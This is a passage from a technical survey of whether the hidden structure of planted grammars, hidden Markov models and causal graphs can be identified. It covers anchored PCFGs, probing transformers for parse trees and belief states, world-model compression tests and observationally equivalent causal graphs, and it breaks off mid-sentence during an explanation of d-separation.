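Suppose "eat" is an anchor for verbs, while "clean" can be a verb or an adjective. After "let's", where only a verb fits, "clean" is as common as "eat". After "go", it is 1.4 times as common, because adjectives fit there too, as in "go bald". The smallest ratio is 1, so the verb category produces "clean" as often as "eat". For a rule A → B C, the method compares A's anchor with B's anchor followed by C's, and corrects for how often B and C produce other words.

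The smallest ratio gives the right answer only if some context isolates the rule. Clark and Fijalkow therefore require *local unambiguity*, which means that each rule must have some string whose trees all use it at the same place, though the rest of the string may be ambiguous. Without this condition, the formula gives only an upper limit on how often A produces d, because other symbols may contribute in every context.

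They also require that adding any new rule to the grammar would enlarge its set of strings. This excludes grammars that split one category into two interchangeable ones or omit a rule the language already permits. Clark and Fijalkow prove that if two PCFGs meet all these conditions and give every string the same probability, they have the same rules with the same probabilities, up to renaming.

Anchors also prevent the recoding that made rule probabilities unrecoverable for general PCFGs, in which B behaves sometimes like a new symbol A′ and sometimes like another, B′. B never produces A's anchor, so neither A′ nor B′ can produce it, and the new grammar cannot generate that word. Hsu and colleagues' negative result still holds, because grammars with so many rules of probability zero form a set of measure zero among all PCFGs.

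Choosing between groupings is harder. The grammar for phrases such as "the red barn" had two rivals, one that groups "red barn" and one that groups "the red". With only the four original phrases, neither grouping has an anchor, so the theorem covers neither grammar. If we add the phrase "the one", the word "one" anchors the unit "red barn", while no single word can replace "the red". The start symbol also needs an anchor, which we can supply by adding the one-word sentence "yes". With both additions, the grammar that groups "red barn" is in the class and the one that groups "the red" is not. A grammarian might use the same substitution as evidence that "red barn" is a unit, but here it is a condition that the planted grammar must satisfy.

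Clark and Fijalkow tested the approach on grammars outside the class their proof covers. They generated 100 random grammars for each setting, with ten hidden symbols, 1,000 words and every possible rule, and sampled a million sentences from each grammar. They gave their practical algorithm the true number of hidden symbols, and it started from each word's immediate neighbours. They compared its trees with the true trees and with those produced by a grammar fitted to the true trees. Accuracy fell smoothly as the grammars became more ambiguous. At the most ambiguous setting, both the algorithm and the fitted grammar did little better than random trees, which suggests that the sentences contained little evidence about their trees.

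The algorithm could work because the random grammars were nearly anchored, meaning that for each hidden symbol, some word almost always came from that symbol. It failed mainly on hidden symbols that rarely produce single words, which are also the obstacle in English. In a corpus of speech to a young child, Clark and Fijalkow found that 70% of noun phrases were one word long and that "he" was always a noun phrase. Fewer than 2% of full clauses were one word long, and full clauses had no usable anchor. The method therefore suits simple sentences better than sentences with clauses inside them, where the tree matters most.

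### Rules with more than two branches

*Beyond Chomsky normal form* (Clark, 2021) extends the result to rules with any number of branches up to a chosen maximum, including rules with only one. The grammar must still be anchored and locally unambiguous, though the start symbol no longer needs an anchor. It must also have the fewest hidden symbols possible for an anchored grammar of the language, and it must be *complete*, meaning it contains every rule the language permits except those that two other permitted rules can replace.

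If nodes can have three branches, the class contains a grammar for the four phrases like "the red barn", and its tree is flat (S → A B C). Neither "the red" nor "red barn" gets its own hidden symbol, because no single word can replace either one. If the language also contains "the one", then "one" can replace "red barn", so "red barn" gets its own hidden symbol, and completeness removes the flat rule as redundant. The tree for the same three words therefore depends on which other phrases the language contains.

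Some very small languages fall outside the class. Clark's example has just three strings: ac, bc and bd. Wherever a fits, b fits too, so completeness requires a rule A → B, and for the same reason it requires D → C. The complete grammar is

$$S \to A\,C, \quad S \to B\,D, \quad A \to B, \quad D \to C,$$

together with a rule that turns each of A, B, C and D into its own letter. The string bc has one tree that starts with S → A C and another that starts with S → B D, so no string isolates A → B or D → C.

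Now suppose each string has probability 1/3. One solution gives S → A C probability 1/2 and both A → B and D → C probability 1/3, which makes the two trees of bc equally likely. Another gives S → A C probability 0.4, A → B probability 1/6 and D → C probability 4/9. The string probabilities stay the same, but the second tree of bc is now four times as likely as the first. Infinitely many other solutions also give these string probabilities. Requiring local unambiguity excludes the whole grammar.

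### Layered grammars in a transformer testbed

Allen-Zhu and Li imposed a different restriction by making their main grammars *layered*. The root is at level 1, every visible symbol is at level 7, and each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the next level. In the five hardest grammars, each level below the root has only three symbols, which makes the strings difficult to parse because a short stretch could have come from many different places in the tree.

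Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose grammars with a "canonical representation" to get the cleanest results about a network's internals. Clark's canonical grammars come with a proof that each language has only one, but Allen-Zhu and Li use the phrase for their layered design. They do not claim that their results cover all context-free grammars. Each symbol has two to four rules, and the generator picks among them with equal probability. They chose equal probabilities for simplicity, because very rare rules would require larger networks and longer training. They say their results extend to moderately uneven probabilities.

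After training networks to predict the next symbol, they fitted probes to the last layer's activations. For every position in a string, a probe predicted the hidden symbol above it at each level of the tree. The probes were linear but could combine activations from all positions. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the hardest grammar.

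| Level of hidden symbol | Plain GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the string) | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

On the easiest of the five grammars, the trained networks scored 100% at every level, and the untrained one scored between 57% and 85%.

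The comparison with the untrained network matters most near the root. Plain GPT-2 beats it by 48 percentage points at level 5 but by only 17 at level 2. An untrained network can do well at level 2 because position alone is a strong clue to the symbol. In a grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print in full, three of the root's four rules begin with the same symbol, so guessing that symbol at the start of a string is right 75% of the time.

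Incomplete learning probably explains part of the decline towards the root. Plain GPT-2 fits this grammar's strings about ten times less closely than the version with relative positions, and its accuracy falls further towards the root. Labels near the root also take longest to appear. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked a plain GPT-2 during training. Its accuracy at level 2 was 68.7% after 2,500 steps, about the same as an untrained network's, and roughly 85% by the end.

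Some labels may also be ambiguous given the string. Allen-Zhu and Li say that a whole string determines its hidden symbols only "with a high probability". This ambiguity can explain very few errors at level 5, where probes on DeBERTa, a network trained to fill in missing symbols, named 99.6% of the labels correctly. At levels 2 and 3, no network exceeded 94.2%, and the results do not show how much of the shortfall comes from the networks' errors and how much from strings with more than one parse.

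Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on three other families of grammars, cfg8, cfg9 and cfg0. These allow rules with a single branch, so their trees are less regular. The networks learned to generate strings from all three families well. But many strings in cfg8 and cfg0 have several parses under the planted grammar, so a position can have more than one correct label, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not fit probes to them.

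They built cfg9 to avoid the problem by allowing only one symbol at each level to have a single-branch rule. They then generated a few strings from each candidate grammar and discarded the grammar if any string had more than one parse. Because the check covered only a few strings per grammar, it makes multiple parses rare but doesn't rule them out. The probing results on the remaining grammars resembled those on the main family.

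### Do layers and equal probabilities remove the rivals?

If a grammar gives each string only one parse, researchers have one correct tree per string to check against. But another grammar can still generate the same strings with different trees, as with the left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of a's.

Layering removes that pair, because a symbol can never contain another copy of itself. It also removes many other trees. Of the 45 trees over five symbols, only two have every symbol exactly two steps below the root with two or three branches at each step. These group the symbols as two then three, or three then two. Equal probabilities also help, because mixing two hidden symbols usually produces rules with uneven probabilities, which takes the grammar out of the class.

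But the two remaining trees are enough for a counterexample. Let the planted grammar be

$$\text{root} \to A\,A \mid A\,B, \qquad A \to ab \mid ba, \qquad B \to cab \mid cba,$$

where each symbol chooses between its two rules with equal probability. The rival is

$$\text{root} \to A\,A \mid C\,A, \qquad A \to ab \mid ba, \qquad C \to abc \mid bac.$$

Both grammars generate the same eight strings, each with probability 1/8. Four have length four, such as abba, and four have length five, such as abcba. The planted grammar divides abcba into ab and cba, and the rival divides it into abc and ba. Both grammars are layered and have equal rule probabilities, the same number of symbols and rules, and one parse for every string, so the 1/k ceiling applies to this pair. An investigator could also fit probes to the rival's labels, so good scores for the planted labels would not show which grammar is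 the true one.

This rival exists because c always appears between two A-like pairs. If the root also had the rule B B, the language would contain strings such as cabcba, and the rival would need a third hidden symbol. Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammars heavily reuse the three symbols at each level, which probably rules out many such regroupings. Clark and Fijalkow's theorem can't confirm this, because every rule in those grammars produces at least two symbols, so no hidden symbol has an anchor.

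All five of the hardest grammars have one kind of rival grammar unless the investigator knows how many symbols each level has. When a hidden symbol appears in several places on the right-hand side of rules, the rival replaces one of those appearances with a new symbol that has the same rules. The rival is still layered, has equal probabilities and generates every string as often as the original. Its brackets are the same, but its labels differ by more than a renaming. Telling the investigator that each level has exactly three symbols rules out these rivals, so the labels are recoverable partly because of that information.

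### Learning rules from local statistics

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) proves a recovery result for layered grammars. These grammars have v symbols at every level, and each hidden symbol has randomly chosen rules with two or three branches. No two hidden symbols at the same level share a right-hand side. The training data contain more than strings, because each sentence comes with a label that names the hidden symbol at the top of its tree.

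Their algorithm works upwards from the sentence. It measures how the presence of each pair of neighbouring symbols correlates with each label. Pairs that come from the same hidden symbol have the same pattern of correlations, up to a scale factor, because a pair is connected to the label only through the symbol above it. Pairs that straddle the boundary between two units correlate much more weakly with the label when the vocabulary is large. The algorithm discards these weak pairs and sorts the others into v clusters, one for each hidden symbol. It then finds the three-branch rules in a similar way, after subtracting the correlations that come from pairs inside each triple. The recovered rules identify possible hidden symbols one level up, and the procedure repeats.

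Parley and colleagues prove that with exact correlations and a large enough vocabulary, this recovers the rules of almost every randomly drawn grammar, up to renaming. Randomness serves much of the purpose that anchors serve in Clark and Fijalkow's theorem, because coincidences that would support a different grouping become negligible as the vocabulary grows. The result covers typical draws, so exceptional grammars may still have rivals. A researcher who designs a small grammar by hand, with three or four visible symbols, can't rely on it.

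They also calculate how many labelled sentences the algorithm needs. If rules with two and three branches are equally likely, the number is proportional to

$$8^{L-1}\, v\, m_3\, m_2^{\,L-1},$$

where L is the number of levels of rules below the label, and each hidden symbol has m₂ two-branch and m₃ three-branch rules. If L is 3 and the grammar uses a fixed fraction of all possible pairs and triples, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the required data by 32.

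Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need data in the same proportion, and their experiments support this. They trained convolutional networks on grammars with vocabularies of different sizes. When they divided each training-set size by the predicted requirement, the learning curves coincided. The same happened for transformers in the setting they tested, where the requirement grows with the square of the vocabulary size. This is evidence that the networks use similar correlations, but the experiments measured how well the networks predicted the label and did not extract rules from them. Parley and colleagues leave next-symbol prediction and recursive rules to later work, so their theorem does not yet cover a language model trained on strings alone.

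### Learning the parts of a grammar

Schulz and colleagues study how networks trained on next-symbol prediction learn the *subgrammars* of a recursive grammar, though they do not try to recover the grammar itself. A typical subgrammar consists of a hidden symbol, such as the unit "red barn", and all the rules needed to expand it. They prove that the divergence between the planted grammar and a model is a sum of contributions from the grammar's main subgrammars, each of which can be divided further in the same way. When they trained small transformers on hand-designed grammars, the contributions fell in parallel, so the networks did not master the simple parts before the complex ones.

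The theorem holds for any PCFG, so each rival grammar divides the same total divergence in its own way. These curves therefore do not by themselves show that a network is learning the planted units. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 after "the", where the grammar gives 0.5, and makes no other errors. The divergence is about 0.03 bits. One grammar assigns this error to the unit "red barn", and its rival assigns it to "the red". Schulz and colleagues used only unambiguous grammars, so no string has several planted trees, but rival grammars remain.

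They also found that a model can reach a low loss while handling recursion poorly. They trained a small transformer on nested brackets and then gave it long contexts for which the correct next-symbol probabilities were always the same. The model's error stayed low on long, shallow contexts but grew as the brackets nested more deeply. Deeply nested strings are so rare in the training distribution that these errors hardly affect the average loss. A grammar reconstructed from such a model's outputs might stop nesting properly at some depth, although the planted rule has no depth limit.

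In another experiment, Schulz and colleagues trained networks on strings from one subgrammar before training them on the full language. For two-layer networks, this could lower the final loss even though they spent less time on the full language. It also made the internals of independently trained networks more similar. On a grammar resembling Python, the average similarity between their attention layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.249 to 0.303 with the longer of two pretraining periods. The networks' internals therefore depended on the order of training as well as the final data.

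In a recovery experiment, this kind of pretraining would also give the investigator extra evidence. A network that first trains on "red barn", "old barn", "red door" and "old door" has seen data that the grammar with the unit "the red" would not have supplied. The 1/k ceiling would no longer apply to those two grammars, because the researchers would have shown the network one of the planted units directly.

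## Hidden states and the smallest model that predicts the same sequences

Clark's canonical grammars exist only for certain languages, but finite automata always have a canonical form. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It is deterministic if the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Every language that a finite automaton recognises has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states, so the strings in the language determine that automaton.

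### Prefixes that can share a state

Suppose researchers use a four-state automaton as the true grammar. It counts the a's in a string, returns to 0 after 3, and accepts the string if the count ends at 0 or 2, so it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's. States 0 and 2 are interchangeable, because from either one the automaton accepts if an even number of further a's follow, as are states 1 and 3. Merging each pair leaves a two-state automaton that tracks only whether the count is odd or even. A network can predict these strings perfectly without distinguishing a count of 1 from a count of 3, so an investigator who can't find four states in it may not have missed anything.

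Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives the general rule. Two prefixes w and v are equivalent for a language L if every continuation z treats them alike:

$$wz \in L \iff vz \in L.$$

The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton can recognise a language L exactly when the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, where two prefixes are equivalent if the same continuations complete them to strings in L. The smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each class. A smaller one would send two inequivalent prefixes to the same state, and so would misclassify one of them when followed by a continuation that separates them. If L consists of a's followed by an equal number of b's, the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on are all inequivalent because each needs a different number of b's to complete it, so no finite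 automaton recognises L.

When string frequencies matter, a stricter rule applies, and two prefixes can share a state only if they give every continuation the same probability. The four-state counter can generate strings by stopping with probability 1/2 whenever the count is 0 or 2, and otherwise adding another a. A string of 2n a's then has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, the same as from a two-state generator, so the 1/k ceiling applies to the pair. If the stopping probability at count 2 is changed to 1/4, the generator still produces the same strings, but the probability of aa falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and a good predictor has to track all four states.

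Under this stricter rule, a generator with few hidden states can require infinitely many predictive states. The symbols a hidden Markov model emits usually don't determine its hidden state, so a predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities may never take the same values twice.

### Sequence probabilities as matrix products

For each symbol x, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a hidden Markov model in state i emits x and moves to state j. Let η be the row of starting probabilities and **1** a column of ones. The probability of a sequence is then

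$$P(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n) = \eta\, T^{(x_1)} T^{(x_2)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, \mathbf{1}.$$

The multiplication adds up the probabilities of all the hidden paths that could have produced the sequence. Here is a model with two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start:

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

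It gives the sequence 00 a probability of 0.26.

Now take any invertible matrix S whose rows add up to 1. Replace η with ηS and each $T^{(x)}$ with $S^{-1}T^{(x)}S$. In the product, every S meets an $S^{-1}$ and cancels, and the last $S^{-1}$ leaves the column of ones as it was. Every sequence keeps its probability. For example,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{turns}\quad T^{(0)} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.425 & 0.275 \\ 0.125 & 0.175 \end{pmatrix}.$$

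State A emits a 0 with probability 0.6 in the first model and 0.7 in the second, but no amount of data can show which is right. Recoding the hidden symbols in a general PCFG had the same effect.

The result is an ordinary hidden Markov model only if none of its entries is negative. If S has 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.75 and 0.25, $T^{(0)}$ becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0.44 \\ -0.04 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

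The entry for moving from B to A is −0.04, which cannot be a probability, but the sequence 00 still has probability 0.26 and all other sequences keep their probabilities. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) studies such *generalized* hidden Markov models, which may have negative entries as long as no sequence has a negative probability.

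A common restriction rules out these recodings: the symbol depends only on the current hidden state, and the next state doesn't depend on the symbol. Then $T^{(x)} = D_x T$, where $T$ contains the jump probabilities and the diagonal matrix $D_x$ contains each state's probability of emitting $x$. A rival with the same number of states must also have this form, so $S^{-1}D_xS$ must be diagonal for every symbol. If no two states have the same symbol probabilities, $S$ can only reorder the states. The argument also requires $T$ to be invertible and every state to have some chance of coming first. X's testbed with four hidden states uses models of this kind. Under these conditions the data determine its jump probabilities, so the poor recovery in its hardest setting must have another cause.

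### What is unique about the smallest linear model

Without that restriction, the smallest hidden Markov model is not always unique, since both ordinary models above have two states. If negative entries are allowed, any two smallest linear models of the same process differ only by a change of basis, and their size depends only on observable probabilities.

To find the size, make a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fill in the probability of the continuation given the history. In the example, the histories "nothing yet" and "0" and the continuations "nothing more" and "0" give

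$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.50 \\ 1 & 0.52 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These rows are linearly independent, and the row for every other history is a linear combination of them, so the smallest linear model has two dimensions. For example, the probability of a 0 after the history "1" is 0.48. The row for this history is twice the first row minus the second, and the same relation holds for every longer continuation. It also holds in every model of the process, whatever its hidden states, because it involves only the probabilities of visible sequences.

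Riechers and Elliott build on a 1997 thesis by D. R. Upper to turn this into a canonical representative. If a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, picks the histories and continuations for the table, then all models of the process give the same matrices. In the example, the canonical coordinates after "1" are 2 and −1, which are not probabilities of hidden states. Their results also give a finite test for equivalence, since two hidden Markov models with n states each generate the same process if they assign the same probability to every sequence of 2n − 1 symbols. For the two models above, comparing the eight sequences of length three is enough.

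The smallest linear model can also be much smaller than the smallest ordinary hidden Markov model. For some processes, a linear model needs only three dimensions if it can have negative entries, but no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate them.

### Beliefs in a transformer's activations

An ideal observer who knows the generator can keep updating the probability of each hidden state as symbols arrive. These probabilities form a *belief state*. After symbol x, the belief η becomes

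$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

In the first two-state model, seeing a 0 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers linearly encode beliefs of this kind. They trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states that each favour one of three symbols. A belief about Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where the possible beliefs form a fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs, the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs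 among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

Beliefs can contain more than the next symbol's probabilities. One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next symbol. But the first observer knows that the symbol after it will be 0, while the second should give that a probability of 1/4.

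Shai and colleagues tested whether networks keep such distinctions with a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. The distances between the belief states that the probe recovered from the transformer closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states appeared only in the activations of all layers together, not in any single layer.

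However, this kind of probe can't show which of several equivalent hidden Markov models the researchers planted. In the second two-state model, seeing a 0 raises the probability of A to 0.55, compared with 0.6 in the first. But multiplying any belief in the first model by S gives the corresponding belief in the second, so if a linear probe reads one set of beliefs perfectly, another can do the same for the other set. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same process, and they expect transformers to encode the geometry of the smallest one.

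### Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested what happens when the smallest linear model isn't an ordinary hidden Markov model. Their three main processes were:

- **Mess3.** The hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it reaches emits its own symbol 85% of the time.
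- **Bloch Walk.** This process has four symbols. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates it, but a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, is enough.
- **Moon.** This process has three symbols and a three-dimensional linear model, but neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate it.

The Bloch Walk can be described without any physics. Its state is a point (x, z) in a disc, starting at the centre. With the parameters in the experiment, the symbols have probabilities

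$$P(0),P(1) = 0.25 \pm 0.069\,z, \qquad P(2),P(3) = 0.25 \pm 0.069\,x.$$

After symbol 0, which had probability p, the new z is (0.069 + 0.25z)/p and the new x is −0.240x/p. The other symbols have similar rules. From the centre, a first 0 moves z to 0.27 and raises the probability of another 0 to 0.269.

Physicists use the same arithmetic to follow a qubit through repeated measurements. Here "quantum" refers to the set of allowed states and the rule for updating them. In a hidden Markov model, every belief is a mixture of finitely many beliefs that are each certain of one hidden state, so the possible beliefs form a shape with finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a pyramid. Quantum states can instead form a disc, whose edge has infinitely many points that aren't mixtures of others, so no finite set of corners can replace it. "Post-quantum" descriptions allow still more general shapes.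 The networks are ordinary programs that store such points as ordinary numbers, without exploiting quantum physics. Riechers and colleagues reject the idea that such networks could replace large quantum computers, because a description of N qubits may need up to $4^N$ numbers.

They trained four-layer transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, all 64 units wide, to predict the next symbol in eight-symbol sequences. They fitted linear maps from the activations of all layers to the beliefs of the smallest model and, for comparison, to those of a classical approximation that uses only the last three symbols. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has 4³ = 64 states, matching the networks' width. The table gives the R² for how well the mapped activations preserved the angles between beliefs in transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network).

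| Process | Smallest exact description | Fit to smallest description | Fit to classical approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three-state hidden Markov model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three-dimensional post-quantum model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights fitted the smallest description poorly. During training on the Bloch Walk, the fitting error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the classical approximation stayed poor. Riechers and colleagues conclude that networks learn the smaller quantum or post-quantum description wherever one exists.

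The results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the networks contain the smallest state in a linearly readable form and that the last-three-symbols description fits them much less well. That classical description is only an approximation, and the experiment includes no larger description that is also exact. In any larger exact model, the smallest state is a linear function of the model's state, so a network that stored the larger state would pass the same test. Finite classical descriptions also exist for the data the networks saw, because a hidden Markov model with enough states can reproduce any distribution over sequences of limited length, and these sequences were very short.

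### Beliefs or next-symbol probabilities?

A network that predicts well must represent the next symbol's probabilities somewhere, since it outputs them. In all three processes in the table, those probabilities determine the whole belief through a linear formula. For the Bloch Walk, z is the difference between the probabilities of symbols 0 and 1, divided by 0.137. A good fit to the beliefs is therefore hard to distinguish from a good fit to the outputs. Riechers and colleagues report stronger evidence in an appendix, from a fourth process called FRDN. FRDN has only two symbols but its smallest model has four dimensions, so the next-symbol probabilities can't determine the belief. The networks again fitted the smallest model better than the classical approximation.

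In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation in six open-weight language models that had not been trained on these processes. They put 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model into the prompt and probed the activations near the end. Across 40 hidden Markov models, the best layer's probe reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Ten of the 40 were versions of Mess3, where no linear probe can separate beliefs from next-symbol probabilities. In two of the other three families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did. In the remaining family, this happened for about half the parameter settings in most of the language models.

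High probe scores still need to be compared with controls. Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with simplified sequences, in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it. In three of the four families, the activations from these sequences predicted the original model's beliefs surprisingly well. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using a network trained on text steered by a hidden variable that moves around a ring of eight states. The network's beliefs were a noisier version of the ideal observer's. But a control network that had seen the eight states just as often, without learning how each one constrains the next, scored within about 0.08 R² of the first network. Most of the probe's score could therefore come from recognising the current state, and only a little from having learned how the states follow one another.

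### A test based on Myhill–Nerode states

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's outputs, rather than its activations as in probing, respect the states of the smallest automaton. Their example shows why checking one symbol at a time is not enough. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal if its column isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, still makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

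The *compression* test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. It samples continuations that the model allows after one prefix and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each symbol a probability above 0.01. The *distinction* test takes prefixes that lead to different states and looks for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model separates correctly, and precision is the share of the model's separations that are correct.

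"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths computed with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

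| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the model trained on shortest paths, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when they replaced 75% of its turns.

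Part of this gap comes from the data. A shortest-path dataset gives no probability to most legal routes, but the compression test reaches its states by random walks. The model trained on shortest paths is therefore tested on many prefixes that had zero probability in its training data, like the transformer that Reizinger and colleagues prompted with impossible strings. Its failures show that it didn't recover the street map, but the map may not have been identifiable from shortest paths. Two transformers trained on the board game Othello differed in the same way. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

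Vafa and colleagues also tested then-current large language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the highest compression score, 0.53.

The 0.01 cutoff makes the compression test strict. Two equivalent prefixes can fail if the model gives some legal turn a probability of 0.011 after one and 0.009 after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such a threshold ad hoc and proposes searching instead for valid sequences after which the model predicts an illegal continuation. One such sequence proves that the model is wrong, without a cutoff for which low-probability continuations count as allowed. But this search would miss a model that treats two equivalent prefixes differently while predicting only legal continuations.

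### Storing more, or less, than the smallest state

A perfect predictor must store at least the smallest predictive state, but real networks can store more. For example, a probe could read the current intersection from the activations of the Manhattan model trained on random walks 99% of the time, yet for half the states the model's outputs still depended on the route taken to reach them.

A network may also form a different representation before it reaches the correct beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The final activations had the geometry of the beliefs, but the activations halfway through the layer formed a different fractal. The attention mechanism had produced it by adding up a separate correction for each earlier symbol. With one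 setting of the process, each step back in the sequence multiplied a symbol's weight by 0.55. Exact belief updating can't use a sum of separate corrections, because the effect of each symbol depends on the ones before it. The second half of the layer then converted the sum into something close to the correct beliefs. An investigator who looked only at the middle of the layer would have recovered a real feature of the computation that isn't the smallest predictive state.

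Networks can also store less. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language or board games, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the network would have to compress it and lose some distinctions. Even a network that stores everything it needs may not store it linearly. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process made of two random bits and a comparison, although a linear probe can't read the beliefs from it, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the state is missing.

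The 1/k ceiling still applies when a network stores extra information. If a network trained on the even-count strings counts a's up to four, that is not evidence for the four-state generator over its two-state equivalent.

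## Causal graphs that fit the same observational data

Causal graphs that fit the same observational data can imply different results when someone intervenes. This matters more in practice than the differences between equivalent grammars, which may differ only in their trees, or equivalent automata, which may differ only in their hidden states.

Two variables are enough to show this. Suppose a survey asks people whether they exercised last week (X = 1) and whether they slept well (Y = 1). Half of them exercised. Of those who did, 90% slept well, compared with 30% of the rest. The answers then have these proportions:

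| | Slept well (Y = 1) | Slept badly (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised (X = 1) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Did not exercise (X = 0) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

If exercise affects sleep, the graph is X → Y, with P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3. If sleep affects exercise, the graph is Y → X, and its parameters come from the columns of the table: P(Y=1) = 0.6, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The two models assign the same probability to each cell of the table, so they are distributionally equivalent.

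Now suppose a health campaign gets everyone to exercise. In the notation of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, do(X=1) means setting X to 1 from outside, and the two graphs give

$$X \to Y:\;\; P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.9, \qquad Y \to X:\;\; P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = P(Y{=}1) = 0.6.$$

The campaign raises the share of good sleepers from 60% to 90% under the first graph but has no effect on sleep under the second. A network trained on the survey can learn every conditional probability in it perfectly, but the survey does not determine which of these two effects is the real one. If researchers plant each graph half the time, the 1/k ceiling on how often a method can identify the planted graph is 50%.

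### How a graph implies independences

With more variables, some pairs usually have no arrow between them, and these missing arrows affect which variables are independent in the data. For the chain a → b → c, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b). The last factor does not contain a, so a and c are independent given b, meaning that a provides no further information about c once b is known.

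A rule called *d-separation* finds all such independences in a graph. To apply it, trace every path between two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows. A variable on a path is a *collider* if the arrows on both sides point into it, like b in a → b ← c. In the version that Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, use, a path is active given a set Z of known variables if

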